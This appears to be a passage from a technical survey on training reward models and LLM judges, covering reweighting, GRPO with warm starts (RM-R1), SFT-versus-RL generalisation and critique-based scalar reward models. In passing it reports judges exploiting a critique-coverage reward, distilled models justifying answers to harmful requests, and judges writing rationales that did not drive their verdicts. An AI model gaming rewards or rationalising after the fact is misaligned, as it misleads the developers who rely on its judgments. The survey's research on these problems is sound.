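A developer who can't produce new pairs can change the weights of the existing ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet first train a reward model as usual, then sample many slightly altered versions of its weights. For each training pair j, they measure how its loss ℓ_j varies together with the loss φ on a chosen set of test pairs:

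$$\chi_j = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

L is the average training loss. A negative χ_j means that giving the pair more weight should lower the test loss. The method is to solve for the weights that should improve performance on RM-Bench's hard pairs while lowering it on the easy ones, and then retrain.

With a 9-billion-parameter backbone, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard pairs but fell from 70.6% to 69.1% on normal pairs and from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy pairs. The method removed much of the model's reliance on style but did not make it better at judging content. RM-Bench no longer counts as held-out data because it supplied the target. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The weights also worked for 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter models from the same family, so a developer could calculate them once on a smaller model.

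Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, instead changes the student's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. A scalar model scores the two answers separately, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Zang's teacher is a small DeBERTa model that processes both answers together and in both directions, and an extra loss pulls the student's attention towards the teacher's. With an 8-billion-parameter student, average accuracy over RewardBench's four groups rose from 68.9% to 73.1%, while training time increased by about 5%. This teacher supplies no verdicts, so the method could be combined with labels from a judge, but the paper does not test whether it narrows the gap between easy and hard pairs.

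### A diagnostic procedure

The table lists held-out sets that distinguish the causes of overfitting. None should share a prompt with the training data, and all but the first need labels that don't come from the teacher.

| Held-out pairs | Gap to measure | Likely cause of a large gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training sources, labelled by the teacher | Accuracy on training pairs minus accuracy on these | Too few examples, or too many passes over them | More prompts, fewer passes, language-modelling term |
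| Correct and incorrect answers, each in a plain and an elaborate style | Easy minus hard, for student and teacher | Style shortcut | Minimally edited pairs, pairs in which the exaggerated style loses, reweighting |
| Pairs from unfamiliar sources | Accuracy on familiar sources minus accuracy on these | Lost language knowledge, or too narrow a range of prompts | Language-modelling term, broader prompts |
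| Pairs with one answer by the teacher | How often the student prefers the teacher's answer minus how often it is better | Bias copied from the teacher | Labels from a different model family, removal of disputed pairs |
| Pairs sorted by distance in representation space | Accuracy on distant pairs minus accuracy on close ones | Weak updates from close pairs | NormBT |

Style-matched pairs, the equivalent of RM-Bench's normal split, are a sensible first test. If accuracy on them is close to 50%, as with the student trained on 1,000 prompts, the student can't yet judge content. Removing a shortcut at that point would leave it with little else to go on, so it needs more or better labels first.

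The next step is to run the teacher on the same pairs. If the teacher does much better than the student, distillation lost something and the remedies in the table are worth trying. If both do badly, the student has probably learned the errors in the teacher's labels, and a different teacher will help more than a different loss. Close pairs are harder for any judge, so the drop described in the last row of the table suggests that the gradient is the cause only if it is clearly steeper for the student than for the teacher.

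With 400 pairs in each of two sets, a gap of less than about seven points could be chance. The 78-point gap in GPT-4o's plain student would be detectable with a few dozen pairs. Once a developer uses a set to choose a remedy or tune a weight, the score on that set is no longer a fair estimate, so at least one set from an unfamiliar source should stay unused until the student is final.

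## Training a judge to reason: the cold-start problem and its remedies

A scalar student needs only the teacher's conclusions, but a student that writes its own assessments must learn how to reach a conclusion, which preference labels don't show. Reinforcement learning (RL) can train this student without example assessments. The model writes an assessment and a verdict, and a program rewards it when the verdict matches the label. However, an untrained judge often writes shallow or malformed assessments, and this reward does little to improve them.

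### What a right-or-wrong reward can teach

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several assessments of the same pair. It calculates each assessment's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the assessment's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes every token of an assessment more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, while limiting how much the model can change.

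Suppose a judge writes seven assessments of a pair, five end in the right verdict, and the reward is +1 for right and −1 for wrong. The advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - 0.43}{0.90} = 0.63, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-1 - 0.43}{0.90} = -1.58$$

Every token in a correct assessment gets the same advantage of 0.63, whether it belongs to the sentence that identifies the error, a remark about formatting or a false statement. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful comparison, and with only two possible verdicts, a random guess is right half the time. If all seven verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. A judge that is right 95% of the time on a pair will get all seven verdicts right about 70% of the time, so easy pairs are mostly wasted.

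The model must also produce a verdict that a program can read. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, applied RL directly to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game, and every run failed. The model wrote long, unstructured answers, and the program could not extract a result to reward. In *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search*, the unstable judge often ignored the three reasoning steps that its prompt required.

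A judge can follow the format and still reason badly. Chen and colleagues compare two 14-billion-parameter judges on a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One chatbot lists eleven symptoms, some not typical of the disease. The other lists seven and explains them. The judge trained by RL from a cold start uses relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity as its criteria, praises the longer list for its range and chooses it. The judge with a warm start gives accuracy the largest weight, 40%, identifies the doubtful symptoms and chooses the other answer. This is a single, hand-picked example, but it shows how a judge can write a plausible rubric that leaves out the most important criterion.

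### The RM-R1 recipe

Chen and colleagues' RM-R1 is a family of judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each judge compares two answers, then chooses A or B. The main versions start from Qwen-2.5-Instruct models.

The team first removed about 30% of the Skywork preference collection because the rejected answers in that part consistently contained a special marker that opens a conversational turn, and the chosen answers did not. A judge could have learned to look only for the marker. The team also added 8,000 pairs about code and 10,000 about mathematics, for a total of roughly 72,000 pairs.

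For the warm start, stronger models wrote reasoning traces for about 8,700 of these pairs. The paper formally describes the teacher as justifying a label it is given. But according to the appendix, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first traces and about 25% reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat questions, so it was presumably not given the labels. OpenAI's o3 then received each wrong trace with the correct answer and wrote a corrected version. The team used Claude first because it gave more weight to safety, while o3 was better on hard tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety.

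The student then learned to reproduce the traces by next-token prediction, in a single pass of only about 68 updates with 128 examples each.

The team used the remaining 64,000 pairs for GRPO, with seven assessments per pair and the +1 or −1 reward from the example above. They also tried a separate reward for correct formatting, but it made no significant difference because the student had already learned the format from the traces.

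In both stages, the prompt tells the judge to classify the request as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning task, such as mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For a chat request, it writes a rubric for the question, weights each criterion and justifies the weights, then evaluates the answers against the rubric, quoting from them. Chen and colleagues call this a chain of rubrics.

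They also trained versions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had already learned to reason from 800,000 examples. They trained these directly with GRPO, without first training them on judging traces. The table gives accuracy for both kinds. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 real-world scenarios, and INF-ORM is the scalar model with the highest average in the paper.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RMB | Average of the three benchmarks |
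|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 70.2% | 59.7% | 66.4% | 73.9% |
| RM-R1, Qwen 14B | 88.2% | 76.1% | 68.8% | 69.2% | 77.8% |
| RM-R1, Qwen 32B | 91.4% | 79.1% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 81.2% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled 7B | 80.1% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% | 69.2% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled 14B | 88.9% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled 32B | 90.9% | 83.9% | 76.7% | 69.8% | 81.5% |
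| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 70.9% | 44.8% | 70.5% | 78.8% |

The two kinds of preparation produced judges with different strengths. At 32 billion parameters, the DeepSeek-distilled judge scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, against 80.2% for the Qwen judge, but it did worse on RMB. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 11 points lower than the Qwen judge on RMB. General reasoning practice seems to help a judge check whether an answer is correct, while traces of actual judging seem to help more with open-ended requests. The comparison isn't exact, because the starting models also differ.

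RM-R1 looks weaker on some tests that its developers did not report. *CE-RM* measured the 32B Qwen judge at 68.6% on JudgeBench but only 59.3% on PPE Correctness, where guessing gives 50%.

### What each stage contributed

Chen and colleagues trained several versions of the 32B Qwen judge and tested them on RewardBench.

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
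| Untrained | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| RL from a cold start | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| + rubrics | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| + sorting by task type | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| + warm start (RM-R1) | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

RL from a cold start with a plain prompt accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, although the paper concludes that RL alone is insufficient. Changes to the prompt added 1.3 points and took almost no extra work. The warm start added the last 0.6, which is about the size of the sampling error on a test with 2,985 pairs. Most of the warm start's gain came from ordinary chat, where RL from a cold start had made the judge worse than it was before training. On reasoning tasks, the warm start lowered accuracy slightly.

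RewardBench may understate the benefit, since all the trained versions score close to 90% on it. The team did not report RM-Bench or RMB results for the cold-start versions. Training stability is the stronger argument for the warm start. When the 14B model was trained with RL from a cold start, its assessments grew steadily longer, and the reward fell sharply near the end. With a warm start, assessments became shorter at first and then longer again, while the reward rose smoothly. F/S-RM, the hybrid of fast scores and slow reasoning, also collapsed when trained with RL alone.

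A separate comparison shows more clearly what the reasoning traces are worth. "Answer-only" models learned to output the correct choice with no reasoning.

| Training of the 32B Qwen model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Distilled traces, the same 9,000 pairs | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| Answer-only, all pairs | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
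| Distilled traces, then answer-only | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| Distilled traces, then RL (RM-R1) | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

With the same 9,000 pairs, training on reasoning traces beat training on answers alone by 2.6 points on average, with the largest gain, 5.1 points, on RMB. It also beat answer-only training that used about eight times as many pairs. Further training the distilled model on answers alone raised its RewardBench accuracy but lowered its RMB accuracy from 72.0% to 65.4%, which eliminated the benefit of the traces on RMB.

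### Does imitating a teacher cause overfitting?

Chen and colleagues say they added RL because distilled judges often overfit to patterns in the training traces. They cite Chu and colleagues for this but do not measure it in their own distilled judge. The only collapse in their paper occurs in the cold-start run, which used RL without distillation. The distilled judge improved from 79.2% to 81.2% after RL, but distillation used 8,700 traces, while RL added 64,000 new pairs and about 450,000 assessments per pass, so the gain could come from the method or from the extra data.

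An appendix gives a theoretical argument. If a shortcut gives the wrong verdict on a fraction ε of the training examples and a larger fraction δ of pairs in general, abandoning it improves the imitation objective by only ε but the expected RL reward by δ. The paper derives ε < δ by assuming that the developer keeps only successful examples for imitation, which removes many cases where the shortcut fails. That assumption fits RM-R1 poorly because the team corrected its wrong traces instead of discarding them, so the difficult pairs stayed in. The imitation and RL stages also drew on the same collection.

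Chu and colleagues' evidence comes from two tasks outside judging. In a card game, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. It trains with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10 and is tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trains with compass directions and is tested with "left" and "right". Each task has a text version and an image version. Both methods started from the same checkpoint and used equal compute. The results below are for the new rules, measured by success rate for cards and accuracy per step for navigation.

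| Task | Before | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused large losses, but RL gained only about three points on the card game. The paper's title also omits that RL worked only after some SFT and could not restore the performance of a model that had received far too much of it.

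Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Their fine-tuned Qwen model solved 98% of familiar Sokoban tasks but none in which the prompt gave the four moves new names. When the team kept the new names in the prompt but scored answers by the old ones, the success rate rose back to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it used the old names regardless of the prompt because the instructions had never changed during training.

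When the team varied the names in training, success with unfamiliar names rose to between 84% and 92%. Adding worked reasoning to the examples raised it to at least 97%, compared with 55% to 76% for RL after a brief warm start. Combining varied names with worked reasoning also improved results on larger puzzles. But these are two narrow tasks, and the team chose the best checkpoints using the same tests it reports. The worked reasoning also came from a model trained with RL, so the supervised model was imitating reasoning learned through RL.

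The result suggests that a student judge may learn to ignore its instructions if they are the same in every trace, as in RM-R1. It would then keep its old criteria when a developer changes the prompt. Varying the wording, the criteria and the verdict format across traces is easy and should reduce this risk.

Too little training can also look like overfitting. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,480 long mathematical solutions and tested them on other subjects. After one pass, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved at mathematics but hardly at all on other subjects, much as earlier papers had reported. With more passes, accuracy on several other subjects first fell, then recovered and ended higher than it had started.

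In Ren and colleagues' experiments, repeating a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. With the number of updates held at 640, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a test of graduate-level science, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. The untrained model scored 44.1%. Clear overfitting appeared only with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased. These results suggest that RM-R1's single pass of 68 updates is more likely to be too short than too long. However, RM-R1 started from models that could already follow instructions, which may need less training than the base models Ren and colleagues used.

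Ren and colleagues also found two problems. Weaker models copied the length of the traces but not the reasoning, and models trained on long traces answered harmful requests more often, frequently after producing reasoning that justified doing so. RM-R1's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions did not fall, but a developer should still check a distilled judge for both problems.

The most direct challenge to Chu and colleagues is that comparisons typically give RL more data, with eight attempts per prompt against one for supervised training. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised training on one correct solution per prompt did worse. When the supervised set matched RL's total of about 138,000 attempts, including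 the wrong ones, the two methods generalised about equally well.

Solutions from the RL-trained model transferred better than those from a stronger 14-billion-parameter model. With the larger dataset, training on a mixture of 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger one did better than RL itself. RL was still needed to train the model that supplied most of that mixture. These results suggest collecting several traces per pair, including some from a model close to the student, instead of relying on a single trace from the strongest teacher available.

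*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still finds that RL has an advantage in models that process images and text, but attributes the gap to training data and proposes filtering the data to close it. The later work therefore gives little support to the idea that supervised training inevitably makes models memorise, though it does support Chu and colleagues' narrower result that training on uniform prompts with little or no written reasoning can destroy a model's ability to adapt.

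### Evidence from judges

Few experiments address the question with judges, and their results are mixed. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges entirely by RL, with no warm start, and compared them with supervised judges of the same size. On new pairs from the training source, the 7B RL judge scored 83.7% and the supervised judge 82.0%. On PandaLM, a test with human labels from a different source, the scores were 78.3% and 73.6%. The larger lead on PandaLM is what one would expect if RL generalises better.

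JudgeLRM may have managed without a warm start because its reward was more detailed than a simple right or wrong. The judge grades both answers from 1 to 10 and earns points for correct formatting, for ranking the answers correctly, for grades close to the reference and for a wide enough gap between the two grades. Removing the last two rewards lowered agreement on PandaLM from 78.3% to 75.8%. Adding a small bonus for longer reasoning did not improve agreement and lowered another accuracy measure by almost four points.

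In Chen and colleagues' tests for the RM-R1 paper, JudgeLRM scored 75.2% on RewardBench and 53.1% on RMB, well below the 7B Qwen version of RM-R1. The two judges learned from different data, so the gap is weak evidence about the warm start. *CE-RM* lists a fairer comparison, between versions of TIR-Judge, a judge that can run code. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter version trained without a teacher scored 71.7% and the distilled version 69.7%. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 73.8% and 73.7%, respectively. A warm start is therefore not always necessary to score well on benchmarks. Liu and colleagues' March 2026 paper compares distilled and RL-only judges when they are used to train policies, a test that may show a clearer difference.

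Supervised training on critiques can also make a judge worse. In *EnGRICH* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues trained two models for three passes on 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. Qwen3-4B stayed at about 72% on new HelpSteer3 pairs but fell from 52.3% to 46.2% on RewardBench 2. Gemma3-12B gained 3 points on HelpSteer3 and almost 9 on RewardBench 2. The effect on unfamiliar pairs depended on the model, so a developer can't assume that a recipe will transfer from one backbone to another.

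A reasonable approach is to run GRPO from the untrained model on a few hundred pairs before paying for warm-start traces. If the judge follows the format and its criteria look sensible, a warm start may add little. The judge needs a warm start if its verdicts are often unreadable or its criteria are always just relevance and clarity.

### Selecting the traces

The usual check keeps a trace only if its verdict matches the label. Xiaohongshu's judge also relies on this check, which removes traces with wrong verdicts but not those that reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. With two possible verdicts, a teacher that guessed would pass half the time.

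*CE-RM* filters more strictly for its pointwise judge. The team started with the Skywork collection and had a 4-billion-parameter model judge each pair several times. They kept only the roughly 29,000 pairs that the model judged correctly at most 60% of the time, because easy pairs contribute little to GRPO. From these they sampled about 12,000 with a balanced mix of tasks.

For each prompt, the teacher, Qwen3-Max, wrote three sets of criteria. Under each set, it graded both answers three times. A pair stayed in the warm-start data only if every grade for the preferred answer was higher than every grade for the rejected one, under all three sets:

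$$\prod_{i=1}^{3}\ \prod_{j,k=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}\big(s^{c}_{ij} > s^{r}_{ik}\big) = 1$$

Here s^c and s^r are the grades for the chosen and rejected answers, i indexes the sets of criteria, and j and k index the repeated grades. If the grades were random and never tied, a pair would pass under one set with probability 1/20 and under all three with probability 1/8,000.

The team then chose the set of criteria whose repeated grades varied least, because vague criteria tend to produce erratic grades. If even those grades varied too much, it discarded the pair. For each answer, it kept the evaluation with the middle score of the three. It also kept only one answer from each pair, so that the student would not learn which answer people preferred before training on the same pair in RL.

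About 2,200 examples survived. For RL, the team relaxed the rule to require agreement under only one set of criteria, which left 5,700 pairs. The filter takes a lot of compute, at 18 evaluations per pair. It also tends to keep pairs on which the teacher is confident, so the student gets few examples of how to judge close comparisons.

*CE-RM* also rewards criteria and evaluations separately during RL, which gives more information about which part of the reasoning helped. The judge writes four sets of criteria for a prompt, then evaluates each answer twice under each set. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher grade. The reward for each evaluation is its own share of correct comparisons. GRPO compares criteria only with other criteria, and evaluations only with other evaluations. With about the same number of generated texts,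 four sets of criteria averaged 77.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 75.3% for three sets.

Xiaohongshu solves the same problem differently. Its judge writes a provisional score after each of its three steps. If the final score is right, training reinforces only the steps with correct scores, and if it is wrong, training penalises only the steps with incorrect scores. This adds almost no overhead, but every step of the task must be able to produce a score that can be compared with the label.

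### Traces written to fit a known answer

RM-R1's corrected traces carry a different risk. About 2,200 of them come from a model that had already been given the correct answer. Such a model may work out why the answer is right, or it may just write a persuasive defence of it. The two kinds of trace look alike in the student's training data, and filtering by verdict can't separate them because the verdict always matches the label. If the label is wrong, the teacher will write a justification for the wrong answer.

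A student trained on many such defences could learn to settle on an answer early and then argue for it. Chen and colleagues did not compare training on the corrected traces with dropping those pairs, so the size of the effect is unknown. Dropping them would also remove practice where a judge needs it most, since most were hard chat questions. A compromise is to show the teacher its wrong trace and ask it to check for errors without revealing the label, then keep the new trace only if the verdict becomes correct.

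Keeping the label hidden doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same HelpSteer3 pairs, and counted a critique as flawed if it missed the human critique's main points. Even when the verdict was right, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1's 7B DeepSeek-distilled version. For mathematics problems, right answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

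In one example, a judge compares two accounts of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. A reward based only on the verdict would give the judge full credit even though it missed those errors.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also RM-R1's main teacher. If its critiques of the Skywork pairs were as unreliable as those in HelpSteer3, about a third of the traces with correct verdicts would have had weak reasons, and RM-R1 would have learned to imitate those weak reasons.

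These percentages depend on how well a model can recognise a flawed critique, which the team tested on 49 critiques it had labelled by hand. GPT-5-mini was 49% accurate when asked directly whether a critique was sound, and 86% accurate when asked to compare the critique's main arguments with those of a human. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the percentages above, reached 92% with the same comparison. The sample is small, and the method counts a judge as wrong if it finds a good reason that the human critic overlooked.

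### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues therefore add a bonus for critiques that resemble human ones:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{critique}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

R_critique is 1 if a critique's similarity to the human critique is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A critique with a wrong verdict earns nothing, because these were almost always flawed. The similarity score also penalises irrelevant points. When the team counted only how many of the human's points a critique covered, the judge tended to exploit the reward.

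With backbones of 7 and 8 billion parameters, judges trained with the bonus began to outperform judges trained on verdicts alone after about 70 updates. Few datasets include human critiques, so the team also trained a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for pairs without them. The team updated MetaRM throughout training because the judge's writing changes, and reported results close to those with human critiques for every pair.

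*EnGRICH* replaces the single similarity score with a checklist. One model writes the key points that a good critique of the pair should make. Another marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the three counts, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that makes two of four points and omits the others scores 0.67. If it misstates one of the others instead of omitting it, the score falls to 0.57.

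The checklist also helps when every assessment of a pair reaches the wrong verdict, so GRPO has no correct assessment to compare with the wrong ones. The judge receives the points that one of its failed critiques missed or got wrong, but not the label, and assesses the pair again. If the new verdict is right, the new assessment replaces the failed one.

Li and colleagues used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. The table shows results for Gemma3-12B. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 whose critiques GPT-5.5 judged to be flawed.

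| Training | Average of seven benchmarks | Flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on verdicts alone | 67.4% | |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 67.2% | |
| *EnGRICH* | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| without second attempts | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| without the critique reward | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| with critique supervision only where human critiques exist | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| without further training of the checklist writer | 66.7% | 23.0% |

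In this test, Wang and colleagues' method was no better than ordinary GRPO, and with Qwen3-4B it led by only 0.3 points. *EnGRICH* gained about three points with both backbones. But the version with a fixed checklist writer did slightly worse than GRPO on verdicts alone, so a critique reward seems to improve accuracy only if the model behind it keeps improving during training. That adds considerable complexity for about three points, and is easier to justify when people will read the critiques or use them to revise answers.

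A judge may write a critique that matches a human's reasons but did not determine its verdict. The model could settle on an answer while reading the pair and then write the explanation that usually goes with it. Neither paper's measure of critique quality would detect this, because both compare the critique only with a human one. A developer can test for it by replacing the judge's critique with a sound argument for the other answer and then letting the judge give its verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the judge is probably not relying on what it writes.

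## Reward models that write a critique and then score through a scalar head

Even when a generative judge's critique determines its verdict, the judge must output that verdict as a letter or a grade, which loses much of the detail in its assessment. A reasoning-then-scoring model also writes a critique, but uses a scalar head to compute the score.

### What a printed grade loses

Giving the judge more grades does not eliminate ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi let GPT-4o choose from 99 grades instead of 9, the share of RewardBench pairs whose two answers had the same most likely grade rose from 17% to 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 35% to 24%. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that the best range of grades depended on the judge and the dataset.

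Taking the mean of the grade distribution recovers some of the detail, but less when the judge writes an explanation first. With Llama-3.1-8B grading single answers, the mean beat the most likely grade by 7.1 points on RewardBench without an explanation and by 3.1 points with one.

A scalar head can instead read the internal vector from which the model would have produced the grade. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning and, alongside it, a scalar model that read the same text up to the point where the judge prints a grade. The scalar model's rankings matched the true rankings markedly better than the judge's.

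A scalar head with no critique to read has a different weakness, the reliance on surface cues that the plain student in *RM-Distiller* showed.

### Critiques from a teacher

The simplest way to give a scalar model some reasoning is to add it to the input. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a short critique of each answer, appended it to the answer, and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text with a Bradley-Terry loss. They used 5,000 human-labelled pairs, six critics and three backbones. Two backbones were base models, and the third, Command R, had already been trained on a large amount of preference data. The table gives accuracy averaged over RewardBench's four groups.

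| Critic | Llama-2-7B base | Command 35B base | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 56.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Command R+ | 54.7% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

Good critiques helped both base models, but those from the weakest critic made the smaller model worse. Command R gained less than a point from GPT-4 Turbo's critiques and lost accuracy with each of the other five critics. The averages are low partly because nearly all of these models did worse than guessing on ordinary chat. This problem disappeared with 10,000 training pairs.

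Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 preference pairs, because 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave a better 35B reward model than 200,000 pairs without critiques. The same calculation gives about 18 pairs for Command R+'s critiques, which no longer had an advantage at 200,000 pairs. These ratios are for a base model and would be much lower for Command R, which hardly gained from critiques.

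The team also asked Command R+ to critique each answer and then grade it from 0 to 10. Its grades put the better answer ahead in 36.9% of reasoning pairs. The 35B base model, trained with a scalar head to use Command R+'s critiques, was right on 81.4%. Part of the difference comes from ties, which counted against the grades, and part from the human labels, which only the scalar model was trained on. Still, a critique seems to contain useful information that the grade after it does not.

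The drawback is that the reward model can't write the critiques itself. Scoring 800,000 answers during policy training would require 800,000 critiques from the outside critic, so the developer would have to run the generative judge as well as the scalar model.

### CLoud: a reward model that writes its own critiques

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) removed the outside critic in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. Their model, CLoud, has a language head that writes a critique and a scalar head that uses the critique to score the answer, both on the same backbone. A teacher, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, supplied all the supervision by choosing between two answers to each prompt and writing a critique of each.

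Training has three steps. The backbone and language head first learn to imitate the teacher's critiques. The fine-tuned model then writes its own critique of every answer in the training set, and these replace the teacher's. Finally, the team adds a new scalar head and trains the whole model on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,\hat c_w) - r(x,y_l,\hat c_l)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

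Here ĉ_w and ĉ_l are the model's own critiques of the winning and losing answers. L_text is the next-token loss on those critiques, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the model could lose its ability to write critiques as it learns to score.

The second step replaces the large model's critiques with the smaller model's because those are the only critiques the scalar head will read when the reward model is used. Suppose the teacher's critiques are nearly always right when they mention an arithmetic error. A head trained on them learns to lower the score sharply whenever a critique mentions such an error. An 8-billion-parameter model's critiques will sometimes mention errors that don't exist and miss real ones, but the head would give them just as much weight. A head trained on the smaller model's critiques can learn how much weight to give them and when to rely on the answer itself.

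Ankner and colleagues tested this by training a version of CLoud directly on the teacher's critiques. The table gives the results in percentage points. In the best-of-16 test, the reward model picks one of 16 answers to each Arena-Hard prompt, and the score is how often the chosen answer beats a larger chatbot's answer.

| Comparison | Test | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud minus plain BT | RewardBench | +4.65 | +5.84 |
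| | Best of 16 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Trained on teacher's critiques minus CLoud | RewardBench | −5.60 | −3.03 |
| | Best of 16 | −3.31 | −1.56 |

With the 8B backbone, the model whose head was trained on the teacher's critiques therefore scored about a point below the plain BT model on RewardBench. In the best-of-16 test, training on these critiques gave worse results than plain BT at both sizes. The 70B model lost less, perhaps because its own critiques were closer to the teacher's. One weakness of the best-of-16 figures is that the judge was again Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, whose critiques CLoud had learned to imitate.

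*MM-RLHF* (2025), which trains a reward model for images and video, instead trains the scalar head on reference critiques, because the model's own critiques are noisy early in training. CLoud deals with that noise by training the model to write critiques before adding the head. Human annotators wrote the first versions of the *MM-RLHF* reference critiques as notes. These were accurate but too brief to improve the model much, so the team used GPT-4o to expand them.

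Ankner and colleagues also tried averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques of each answer. This raised accuracy only on RewardBench's reasoning group, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. Within that group, the 8B model improved consistently only on answers of one or two sentences. On longer answers, accuracy fell after eight critiques. Averaging didn't help in the best-of-N test, so for most uses a single critique is enough.

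### Critic-RM: filtering self-written critiques

CLoud needs a teacher that writes better critiques than the student, which a developer of the strongest available model doesn't have. It also learns from every critique the teacher writes, good or bad. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with Critic-RM. The backbone, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a grade from 1 to 10. The team keeps a preference pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average grade. The same model then either grades the ten critiques and keeps the best two, or writes new critiques that summarise them.

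The two training objectives need different amounts of practice. Critique writing improves with repeated passes over varied critiques, while a scalar head tends to overfit after a single pass. Critic-RM therefore changes the weights of the two losses during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$$

During the first pass, λ is 1, so the model trains only on writing critiques. During the second, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes dominant. Keeping λ constant or reversing the order gave worse results. A third pass did not improve results.

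Yu and colleagues also retrained the earlier designs on their own data and backbone, which is fairer than comparing results across the original papers. CrossEval, which tests single and combined skills, is out-of-distribution.

| Model | RewardBench | CrossEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 84.0% | 71.8% |
| Plain BT | 86.4% | 70.1% |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 87.3% | |
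| CLoud | 87.6% | 72.0% |
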